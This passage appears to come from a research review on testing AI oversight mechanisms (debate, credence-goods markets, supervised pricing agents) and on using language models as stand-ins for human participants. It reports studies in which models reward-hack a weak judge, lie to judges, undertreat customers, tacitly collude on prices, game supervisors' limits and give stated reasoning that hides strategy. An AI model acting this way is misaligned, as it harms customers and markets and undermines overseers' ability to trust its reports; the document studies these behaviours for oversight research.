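Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to 50% even if the debate had only confused people into guessing. After debate, 53 of 92 answers were correct, compared with 39 of 80 with a single adviser, a difference that chance could easily produce. Another group, which read debates before discussing them, is more informative because it started at 52.0%. Its accuracy rose to 63.0% after reading, but this gain was not statistically significant after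 correction for multiple tests. Debate probably helped these judges, but less than it helped the readers of stories.

Discussion between the judges did not improve accuracy. When the researchers combined the judges' separate verdicts by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This result suggests spending money on more independent judges rather than on meetings between them, but it comes from a reanalysis of the same participants' answers and needs to be tested in a new experiment.

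Language models that judged the same debates were right most of the time even before the debate. After it, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a change that could be due to chance), and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also prompted models to hold false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the correct statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. A model may maintain such a belief as part of a role, so this is weak evidence about how it would revise a belief of its own. Still, depending on the model, a designer who used one in place of human judges could have concluded that debate helps, hurts or does nothing.

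These experiments all used debate to inform a judge, but debate was originally proposed as a way to train AI systems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The solver's reward *r* was the share of eight verdicts that accepted its answer. Without an opponent, the solver learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then added a critic that argued against each solution and whose reward was 1 − *r*. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

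In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. A length limit can therefore decide whether debate works, so experimenters should treat it as part of the mechanism. The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but success in every game declined as the overseen system became stronger.

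### Paying judges and pricing their time

Michael and colleagues came closest to an induced-value design. Their judges scored

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who reports 50% at the start and stops scores log₂(0.5) = −1. The actual judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, −1.24 with a human adviser, −1.20 in debates between copies of GPT-4, and −1.16 with GPT-4 as adviser. Except in the human debates, they would have scored better by admitting at once that they did not know, even though at least 74% of their verdicts were correct. The charge for extra rounds explains part of this, and overconfidence probably explains much of the rest. A judge who reports 95% for the wrong answer scores −4.3.

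However, the score only determined a judge's place on a leaderboard, and judges earned the same hourly wage regardless. In 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round. The experiment can't distinguish whether debate encourages hasty verdicts or the judges had too little at stake. Paying judges by a scoring rule would separate these explanations.

The researcher also needs to know the debaters' goals. Judges who questioned GPT-4 as an adviser were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, apparently because it lied badly. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Developers train models to be honest, so a model told to win with a false answer may not do its best, in which case the experiment will overstate how well judges detect falsehoods. Before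 the main experiment, the researcher can have each debater defend false answers with no opponent. If a debater rarely convinces anyone, the judges' high accuracy in its debates is poor evidence that they could detect falsehoods from a system that does its best to win.

Few experiments report what judging costs. Khan and colleagues' annotators spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, a judgement costs about $3.10. Debate raised human accuracy by 28 percentage points over unaided guessing, so each additional correct verdict cost about $11. This estimate is rough because the hours cover all conditions, including training. Logging time separately for each condition would allow a proper comparison. Experimenters could also pay judges a fixed amount for a correct verdict and sell them further rounds at a stated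 price, which would show how much judges think another round is worth.

### Experts who diagnose and sell the cure

A judge in a debate only has to choose an answer, but a car owner relies on the same garage to diagnose a fault and repair it, and may never learn whether the repair was necessary. Economists call such services credence goods. An AI agent that both finds and fixes faults in a company's software is in the same position as the garage. It can undertreat (do too little to solve the problem), overtreat (do more than the problem needs) or overcharge (bill for work it didn't do).

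The 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested remedies on people, and Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* tested them on copies of GPT-5.1. Four experts each post a low price for a small treatment and a high price for a large one. Each of four customers either picks an expert, or stays out and earns 1.6. Half of the customers' problems are expected to be big. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. The large treatment costs the expert 6 and solves any problem, while the small one costs 2 and solves only small problems.

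With no further rules, a selfish expert always provides the small treatment and charges the high price. The customer then expects 0.5 × 10 minus that price, so with whole-number prices it is worth entering only at a high price of 3 or less. Customers earn 2 on average and experts 1, for a market total of 12. Two rules could improve on this:

- **Verifiability.** The customer can see which treatment the expert provided, so the expert has to charge the matching price. Experts still prefer the treatment with the larger margin. Prices of 3 and 7 give the same margin of 1 on both treatments, which removes the reason to cheat, and competition should lead experts to post them. The customer then expects 10 − 5 = 5.
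- **Liability.** The expert has to solve the problem but may still overcharge. Customers therefore look only at the high price, which competition should push down to 5. The customer again earns 5, and the expert earns 1 after average costs of 4.

Either rule should double the market total to 24. Liability worked for people and for GPT-5.1. In the single-round markets with GPT-5.1, every customer entered under liability, whatever the experts' goal. But experts with no stated goal posted a high price of 8, so customers who paid it earned 2 instead of the predicted 5.

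Verifiability was less successful. In single-round markets, experts with no stated goal posted average prices of 4 for the small treatment and 7 for the large one. Their margin was 2 on the small treatment and 1 on the large one, so customers should have expected to get the small treatment every time and earn 5 − 4 = 1 on average, less than from staying out. All the customers entered anyway. They seem to have looked at the prices without working out which treatment the expert would choose as a result.

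The table compares how often human participants and GPT-5.1, as experts, undertreated customers with a big problem in 16-round markets. In the reputation condition, customers could recognise experts they had visited before.

| Rule | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 99.8% | 100% | 2% |
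| Reputation | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Verifiability | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0.2% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

Verifiability and reputation each reduced undertreatment among people, though verifiability reduced it much less than theory predicts. Neither had much effect on GPT-5.1, whose behaviour depended almost entirely on the goal in its prompt. A designer who relied on the human results would expect that recording an AI repair agent's work would restrain it, but these markets suggest that it might not.

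The paper's efficiency figures show the same pattern but are less reliable. Verifiability raised the share of possible gains that people realised from 13% to 34%, and appears to have lowered it from 47% to 9% for GPT-5.1 with no stated goal. If half of the problems are big and experts solve none of them, each trade yields 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 on average, which is at most 32% of the possible gain over staying out. The reported 47% exceeds this limit even though experts undertreated almost everyone with a big problem, so customers in those markets presumably had fewer big problems than the design intended. An experimenter can prevent this by drawing the problems in advance and using the same list under every rule.

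Liability succeeded because the software did not let experts leave a problem unsolved. Outside the laboratory, someone has to establish that the problem remained and that the expert was responsible. The experiment did not include this step, which may be the hardest part of overseeing many kinds of AI work.

### Pricing agents under supervision

A regulator of prices faces a similar lack of knowledge. It can see what sellers charge but not what their costs are or why they chose the price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built a market in which the experimenter knows all of this. Two language models set prices for competing products in each of 300 periods. Leaving aside changes in the currency unit, seller 1 sells

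100 × *e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

units at a cost of 1 each, and seller 2's sales follow the same formula. In the equilibrium of a single period, both charge 1.47 and earn about 22. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93 and earn about 34 on each. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, either can cut to 1.66 and earn about 41, leaving the other with 20. High prices therefore last only if each seller expects a cut to provoke a response.

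Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. GPT-4 still set prices above the equilibrium. Prices were much higher when the prompt warned against actions that undermine profitability than when it mentioned that lower prices increase sales. A later version of the paper reports that the findings hold for GPT-5.2.

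The researchers then used a method that can't be used with people. They reset finished runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. Its prices rose, so reasoning about avoiding price wars probably helps keep prices high.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reproduced the prompt's effect with DeepSeek-V3.1, though at lower prices, and compared three interventions. The table shows average prices on a scale where 0 is the one-period equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price.

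| Intervention | Prompt stressing profitability | Prompt mentioning lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Damages for overpricing deducted from profit | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Changing the agents' profits worked better than warning them, even though the agents saw only their reduced profits and not the formula for damages. But each figure comes from seven runs. The formula also uses the equilibrium price, which a real regulator would have to estimate from incomplete data on costs and demand. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but it changed the market itself, and it is not obvious that a regulator should want prices below equilibrium.

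In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested supervision of individual decisions in a similar two-seller market. The supervisor either logged prices without acting, asked an agent once to revise its price, or vetoed the price. With Claude Sonnet 4, vetoes brought prices down to the competitive level. With DeepSeek-Chat V3, requests for revision pushed prices below that level. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under all three forms of supervision. The estimated effect on an index of overpricing was −0.89 for vetoes and −0.46 for revisions. These estimates suggest that a veto is the stronger intervention, but requests for revision lowered prices more with DeepSeek.

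The models' notes help explain the reversal. DeepSeek's notes treated the supervisor's limit as a target to exceed, GPT-5.4 mini's treated it as a ceiling to price just under, and Claude's described it as something the model had discovered about the market. If a model prices just under the limit, a veto can only bring the price down to about that limit, which in this experiment was presumably above the competitive price. A designer could check this by running the same veto with several limits.

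Anto and Vazquez also compared what the agents revealed in private notes, in public justifications and in a form that asked directly about their strategy. The form was the most informative, but none of the three sources reliably showed how a model had understood the rule. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) likewise recommends against relying on stated reasoning alone and suggests statistical tests on actual prices. Such tests need data on the whole market and a baseline from agents that cannot collude, and they may not identify which agent is responsible.

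Conditions outside the rule also affect behavior. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that oversight could curb collusion among language-model sellers, but that sellers under urgent pressure could keep prices coordinated despite it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that the same base model may price competitively in one deployment and above the competitive level in another. It recommends recording the model version, the prompt, the agent's observations and memory, how the software sampled its replies, and any human overrides, all of which an experimenter also needs to repeat a test.

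### Reporting errors, costs and models

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of an oversight mechanism. Debate experiments usually make half of the positions false, but in deployment most of an agent's reports may be sound. In the following invented example, missing a fault costs $500 and rejecting a sound report costs $20. The totals are averages per report and include the cost of checking.

| Rule | Faults missed | Sound reports rejected | Cost of checking | Accuracy if 5% are faulty | Total cost if 5% are faulty | Total cost if 1% are faulty |
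|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with a human judge | 20% | 10% | $3.00 | 89.5% | $9.90 | $5.98 |
| Review by one model | 40% | 4% | $0.05 | 94.2% | $10.81 | $2.84 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | $0 | 95.0% | $25.00 | $5.00 |

Accepting every report is the most accurate rule, but when 5% of reports are faulty, it is also by far the most expensive. Debate is the cheapest in that case, but it costs more than no oversight if only 1% of reports are faulty. Readers can calculate these costs for their own situation only if the experimenter publishes both error rates and the cost per case. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues partly addressed this problem by measuring the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which gives no credit to a judge who accepts everything.

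Some mechanisms also leave cases undecided. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, accuracy in debates rose to 94%, but only 65% of the questions still had a verdict. The other 35% would have to go to someone else, and the cost per case should include that person's time.

Experimenters should report all these figures separately for each model, along with the number of independent runs. A veto can have the best average result across three models even when one of them responds better to a request for revision. If the mechanisms rank differently across models, the report should not name one as best overall, and whoever deploys a mechanism should repeat the comparison with the model and prompt they intend to use.

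## Whether language models can stand in for human participants

Language models behaved differently from people in several of the markets and debates described so far. Designers may still want to use models as stand-ins, because people take weeks to recruit and must be paid, while a simulated session takes minutes and costs very little. How closely the model has to resemble people depends on how the designer uses its answers. The resemblance doesn't matter for target models and delegates, so this section covers only mechanisms that people will use or help to run.

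### The argument for simulated people

Economists often work out what *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person with stated preferences and information, would do. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) proposes a counterpart called *Homo silicus*. A researcher gives a language model preferences, money and information in a prompt, puts it in a situation, and observes what it chooses. Horton circulated the first version of the paper, which used GPT-3, in 2023.

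The argument for using language models in place of human participants is that developers train them to respond to text much as a person would, and that the training text contains a great deal about people, including everyday accounts of shopping, bargaining and choosing jobs, and most published social science research. A model might therefore predict behaviour that no theory covers.

The premise about training text seems more likely to be true than the other. Developers train chat models to be helpful and honest, but people in experiments are often neither. This may be why language-model delegates in school-choice mechanisms reported their preferences more truthfully than people do.

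One of the paper's demonstrations uses a 1986 survey in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of respondents called this unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4, varied the new price from $16 to $100, and gave the model political views ranging from socialist to libertarian. The simulated respondents generally rated larger increases as less fair, and those on the right objected less. The original survey had tested neither pattern, so both are predictions that researchers could test with people.

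Horton and colleagues compare their simulations to economic theory rather than to data, and they accept that the results need to be confirmed with people. They see piloting as the most obvious use. They have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.

### Four uses

A model can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. The table lists four purposes, from least to most demanding.

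| Use | What the model has to get right | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting instructions | Where a reader might misunderstand | Some needless editing |
| Choosing which treatments to run | The direction or order of the effects | A good treatment that nobody tests |
| Predicting a treatment effect | The size of the effect | A badly planned experiment, or the wrong choice between two mechanisms |
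| Replacing human data | Size, variation and differences between groups, in the setting itself | A false conclusion about people, with no human data to expose it |

Researchers need very little evidence that language models behave like human participants to use them for piloting an experiment. If a model reads the audit game's instructions and mistakes the penalty for a reward, the designer can reword the sentence, and a few pilot sessions with people will show whether the new wording works.

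When a designer uses a language model to choose which treatments to test with people, good treatments may be dropped without anyone noticing. Suppose the designer has twenty versions of a reporting rule and money to test four. The human test will show whether the model wrongly favoured any of those four, but not whether it wrongly rejected any of the other sixteen. The designer can limit this risk by using one of the four places for a version picked at random from those the model rejected.

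### How well models predict experiments

The best-known evidence in favour is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. They gave GPT-4 a description of a respondent, the message that respondent would have seen and the survey question, and asked it to predict the answer. Its predicted treatment effect was the difference between its average predicted answers in two conditions.

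These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled forecasts from people. The correlation remained high for studies that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though comparable to that of expert forecasters. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the 156 effects the original experimenters had hypotheses about and found a correlation of 0.81.

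GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Bickley notes in a commentary on the study. Predicting twice the true effect gives as large an error as predicting zero. In the reanalysis by Shao and colleagues, GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than if it had predicted zero every time. When they rescaled its predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction grew to 66%. A designer could therefore have used GPT-4's ranking of treatments directly, but would have had to shrink its predicted effect sizes before using them.

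GPT-4's success was also recent. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts. According to Bickley, the *Nature* study found that the average of GPT-4's and people's forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

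In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to forecast the treatment effects of economics studies directly, without simulating participants. Each model read a study's registered plan and made its forecasts without web access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Errors are in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. The table covers the 862 effects, from 21 papers, that became public after the newest model's training cutoff.

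| Forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Zero every time | – | – | 0.040 |

The median error of 0.053 is small, but because most effects are small, a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual study would also have made fairly small errors (middle row). GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted zero. Part of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the studies' own results, which no forecaster can predict.

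The forecasts only slightly overstated the differences between effects. When GPT-6 Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 SD larger than another, the actual difference averaged 0.086 SD. The improvement over GPT-4 may come from better models or from asking for the effect directly, but we can't tell which because the two studies differ in both respects.

The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results, and for five of the six models the ranges contained between 75% and 83%. Predictions with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. A designer who can afford human sessions for only three of ten candidate mechanisms might therefore test those where the range is wide and the decision depends on the result.

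These results come from studies that were probably easier to forecast than most. Vivalt drafted 14,103 questions, but most could not be matched to a unique published number. Vivalt also favoured studies with detailed plans, and longer plans generally led to better forecasts. A few papers account for much of the total error, so the forecast for any one new mechanism could be far worse than the average.

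In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) distinguishes measurements, such as the share of voters who favour a candidate today, from forecasts of something countable, such as the ballots. Recht remains puzzled by the enthusiasm for simulated respondents but sees nothing wrong with modelling when the aim is prediction. A treatment effect in a planned experiment is countable in this sense, and running the experiment will show whether the forecast was right. But a designer who reports simulated answers as people's opinions of an audit rule is claiming to have measured those opinions, and good forecasts don't justify that claim.

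Designers often need to know whether one feature changes the effect of another, for instance whether a larger fine deters more when the overseer announces the audit rate. Language models predict these interactions less well than they predict the effects of single features. *The AI interviewer* cites Cui and colleagues' replication of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

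### What a match with human results shows

Researchers often validate a simulation by testing whether its effect is close enough to the human effect. Shao and colleagues show that a model can pass this test while ignoring the treatment altogether. In their version of the test, a prediction passes if the 90% interval for its difference from the human effect lies within a chosen margin δ. If *b* is the human effect and *SE* its standard error, a fixed prediction of zero passes whenever

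|*b*| + 1.645 × *SE* < δ.

If the human effect is 0.08 SD, the standard error is 0.05 and the margin is 0.20, the left side is 0.16. This is below the margin, so a prediction of no treatment effect passes. The experimenter can calculate this before running any model.

In the archive from the *Nature* study, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 effects at a margin of 0.20. Predicting zero would also have passed on 42 of those 58. A simulation that was as noisy as GPT-4 but never responded to the treatment would have passed on about 61, so the total number of passes is not evidence in GPT-4's favour. Among the effects where predicting zero would have failed, GPT-4 passed on 16, and the unresponsive simulation would have passed on fewer than two. GPT-4's predictions therefore do contain some information about these treatments, which the usual score does not show.

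Shao and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate the participants in two experiments on social norms. In one, which had 4,003 American participants, the treatment group learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message had little effect on willingness to speak up about the subject, both among people (0.007 SD) and in the simulation (0.028 SD). But it shifted people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 SD and the simulated participants' by only 0.065 SD, less than a fifth as much. Two smaller models also passed as accurate on willingness to speak up, even though their effects had the wrong sign.

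Before a model stands in for people in an audit experiment, it should therefore reproduce a human effect that is clearly different from zero. Reproducing Rauhut and Junker's finding that a larger fine reduces theft would be a better test than reproducing the result of a treatment that had no effect.

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of benchmark. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some of them saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. Three models then rated the same headlines, with each participant's political affiliation and other details in the prompt.

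| Raters | Share of variation due to the label | Preference for headlines from their own side over the other's |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | none |

The label had a statistically significant effect in all three models, so a researcher using any one of them would have concluded that labels work. Only GPT-5.2 showed an effect close in size to the one in human participants. The figure for Llama may overstate how much the label changed its ratings, because the effect is measured as a share of the variation in ratings, and that share also depends on how much raters differ for other reasons. If simulated people differ half as much as real ones, the same small shift in ratings accounts for about four times as large a share of the variation.

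In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulations also work for groups. They used GPT-4o to repeat a 2022 study of foreign-policy decisions, in which people chose alone, in groups of equals or as advisers to a leader. One task described the same options in terms of lives lost or lives saved. The simulations led to the same conclusion as the human data in all three experiments with individuals, and the effects were in the same direction in five of six group comparisons.

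Guessing by coin toss would match at least five of the six directions 11% of the time, so the group result alone is weak evidence. GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of the human study, which was several years old. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to find treatments worth testing on human groups, which is about as much as these results support.

In another group experiment, Shao and colleagues found that simulated participants can perform too well to show an effect seen in humans. Groups of five people had to pool 30 facts, with each person knowing only some of them, and an AI facilitator raised the number they mentioned by 2.9. Groups made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned 27.2 facts without any help. The facilitator could add at most 2.8, so the simulation could not have reproduced the human effect. The same problem could easily affect research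 on oversight, because a model that already finds nearly every planted fault in a report will make a checklist for human auditors look worthless.

### Failures and tests for them

Simulated people differ too little from one another. In the snow-shovel study, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times for about half of the combinations of price and political view. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) had described the problem in GPT-3.5, and it persists in newer models. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Aaron Smith, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that simulated survey respondents make some opinions look nearly universal and exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

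Simulated participants that match the human average but not the variation between people can reverse a conclusion about a mechanism. Suppose half of all people stop committing violations once the announced audit rate exceeds 0.35, and the other half only once it exceeds 0.65. A model that gives every simulated person the average threshold of 0.5 predicts that a rate of 0.55 will stop all violations, when half of the people would continue committing them.

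Experimenters can test whether simulated participants vary as people do by comparing whole distributions of answers, within each group as well as overall. If simulated groups differ too much from each other and their members too little, the two errors can cancel in the overall spread. Raising the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, increases the spread, but the added variation may be noise rather than differences between people. An experimenter can check by asking every simulated person the same question twice, since differences between people should persist across both answers.

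Giving models more detailed descriptions of individuals has not yet solved the problem. A digital twin is a model prompted with a large amount of information about one real person. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions in digital twins.

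Errors in the size of simulated effects are harder to correct than the *Nature* study suggests, because the effects can be too large or too small. GPT-4's effects were about twice the size of the human ones, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's effect on beliefs was a fifth of the human one. An experimenter therefore needs results from several human experiments similar to the planned one, to fit a line that predicts human effects from simulated ones. A slope of 0.5 means the simulated effects should be halved. If the points lie far from the line, rescaling won't make the simulated sizes usable. The correction matters even for planning, since an experiment designed around an effect twice the true size will have about a quarter of the participants it needs.

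Another warning sign is that a model's prediction of an experiment's results can differ greatly from what its own simulation of the experiment produces. *Automated Social Science* (2024) describes a system that ran experiments on simulated people and also asked the model to predict the results. The predicted effects were on average 13.2 times as large as the simulated ones. An experimenter who gets similar answers from both methods has slightly more reason to trust them.

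Results can also depend on the wording of the prompt, though Vivalt's direct forecasts changed little under different prompts. Henning and Camerer describe work by Schröder and colleagues, who slightly altered moral scenarios, found that models reacted to the changes more than people did, and concluded that models are unreliable stand-ins. Henning and Camerer call this pessimism short-sighted, because developers have fixed other flaws within months or years. They may be right about future models, but experimenters have to use the models that exist now.

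Researchers who are free to choose the prompt may also choose one that fits their data but fails in other settings. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example. Suppose that in a game where people divide $20 with a stranger, most give between $6 and $9. A model told to pick a random number between 6 and 9 matches these data perfectly, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. The prompt "You are self-interested but fair" might match the data equally well and still apply to the smaller sum. Testing the prompts on a held-out half of the $20 data would not expose the bad one, because both halves come from the same game.

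Manning and Horton chose prompts using one game and tested them on a different one. In their game, each player requests an amount of money and earns a bonus for requesting exactly one unit less than the opponent. Prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning carried over to four new versions of the game and reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with an unprompted model. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes fitted the original data but did not carry over reliably.

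The last common failure is that a model repeats a published result from memory, which provides no evidence about a new mechanism. Experimenters can ask whether the model recognises the study, as in the forecasting markets described earlier, but recognition does not prove that the model copied the result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the American climate experiment in all 20 attempts but never reproduced its 79% figure.

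Rewording the experiment is a stronger test. Horton and colleagues translated the snow-shovel question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods and events (bread before a holiday, for example) and ten more meant to produce different answers. They found the effects robust to dozens of such changes. The model was therefore probably not relying only on memorised wording about shovels, but it may still have relied on the general finding that people dislike price increases in emergencies.

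Results published after the model's training ended are the best test, but the experimenter still has to check for earlier leaks in conference talks, abstracts and news reports, as Vivalt did. She also asked the models to say when they remembered a result. They reported remembering results from some of the papers she had excluded because of earlier disclosures, but from none of those she kept. When she removed the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, up to half of the sample, the remaining forecasts were still more accurate than using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast.

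### Why play is harder to simulate than answers

A small error in how a model responds can grow in a market or a repeated game, because each round's choices determine what everyone sees in the next round. In a survey experiment, by contrast, the researcher writes everything the respondent sees, and one respondent's mistake affects nobody else.

The forecasting market with positive feedback, described in an earlier section, shows by how much. The price there is (20/21) × (*f* + 3), where *f* is the average forecast, and its correct value is 60. Suppose that people forecast the last price, and that simulated people do the same but add 1. In a survey about next period's price, the model would be off by less than 2%. In the market, the error enters the price, the next forecast starts from that price, and the model adds another 1. If *d* is the distance of the price from 60, then

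new *d* = (20/21) × (old *d* + 1).

The human price would have stayed at 60, but the simulated price rises from 60 to 67.7 after ten periods and 78.3 after fifty, and it approaches 80. Under negative feedback, where high forecasts lower the price, the same error never moves the simulated price more than 1 away from 60. The same model could therefore be a good stand-in for people under one mechanism and a terrible one under the other, and we could not tell which from its accuracy on single questions.

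Adding more simulated participants does not remove this error, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. If six people each misjudge the price in their own way, their mistakes partly cancel in the average.

Errors can also lead simulated players into situations that people never reach. If the price reaches 80 only in the simulation, there may be no human data to check the model's behaviour at that price against. Survey experiments are therefore the most favourable case for stand-ins. For a mechanism with several rounds, the experimenter should compare the model's full sequence of play with that of human players.

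### Correcting the model with a human sample

An experimenter who can recruit some people can combine their answers with a model's through prediction-powered inference, which corrects the model's average answer by the error measured on a human sample. Shao and colleagues trace the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, and its use with mixed samples of people and models to Broska, Howes and van Loon.

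Suppose a designer wants to know the average probability that judges assign to the correct answer after reading a debate. The designer has descriptions of 5,000 potential judges, and a model predicts an average of 0.70 for them. Another 200 people from the same population read the debate and report 0.61 on average. The model's average prediction for these 200 was 0.72, which is 0.11 too high. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.11 = 0.59.

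It may seem odd that the estimate is lower than what the 200 people reported. The model predicted slightly higher answers for them than for the whole population, which suggests that the sample happened to include people who give high answers. The method adjusts for this luck of the draw. The general formula is

estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the people in the sample − model's average for the population),

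where λ is the weight given to the model. A weight of 1 gives 0.61 − 0.02 = 0.59, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. If the model is 0.11 too high for everyone, this bias is in both of its averages and cancels. The estimate is therefore right on average even when the model is wrong, although a bad model makes it less precise.

How much precision the model adds depends on ρ, the correlation between people's actual answers and the model's predictions for the same people. If the number of simulated answers is very large, the variance of the estimate is the variance of (answer − λ × prediction) divided by the number of people *n*. The best weight is ρ times the standard deviation of the answers divided by that of the predictions. With this weight, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times what it would be with people alone, so the sample is worth

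*n* / (1 − ρ²)

people. For 200 people and a correlation of 0.6, this is 200/0.64, or about 312. The table gives the value of the same 200 people in other cases. The last column assumes that answers and predictions vary equally.

| Correlation ρ | Best weight, very many simulated answers | Best weight, 200 additional simulated answers | Weight of 1, very many simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
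| 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 220 | 209 | 143 |
| 0.6 | 312 | 244 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 294 | 500 |

If simulated answers have a correlation of 0.3 with human answers, adding an unlimited number of them to a sample of 200 people improves the estimate only as much as adding 20 more people would. If the simulated answers are given a weight of 1, the estimate is worse than one from the 200 people alone.

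The correlation of 0.81 from the *Nature* archive does not belong in this table because it compares treatment effects across experiments, whereas ρ compares individual people under the same treatment. A model that gives everyone in a condition the same answer could predict every treatment effect perfectly and still have no correlation with individual answers within a condition. If the model understates differences between people, a larger weight compensates, but no weight can recover differences that the model does not predict at all.

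To estimate a treatment effect, the experimenter can correct the average in each condition and subtract one from the other. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when this and related estimators improve precision, and provides software that chooses an estimator and divides the budget between people and predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that a human participant costs $5, a prediction costs 5 cents and the budget is $1,000. The money buys either 200 people and no predictions, or 190 people, predictions for all of them, and 810 further predictions. If the correlation between predictions and human responses is 0.6, the mixed sample is as precise as a sample of 268 people without predictions. If the correlation is 0.3, the equivalent is only 205 people, which hardly justifies the extra work.

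The method depends on three assumptions. The human sample and the simulated profiles must come from the population the designer cares about. If the 200 judges are students and the profiles describe the general public, the correction measured on students may be wrong for everyone else. The people and the model must also face the same mechanism and receive the same instructions. Finally, the designer has to finalize the prompt before seeing the human answers used for the correction, because a prompt adjusted to fit those answers will make the model's error look too small.

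The model must not have learned from those answers either. Manning and Horton think it is impossible to guarantee this with existing data, because nobody outside the developer can be certain what a model was trained on. Collecting new human data after the model's release largely solves this problem.

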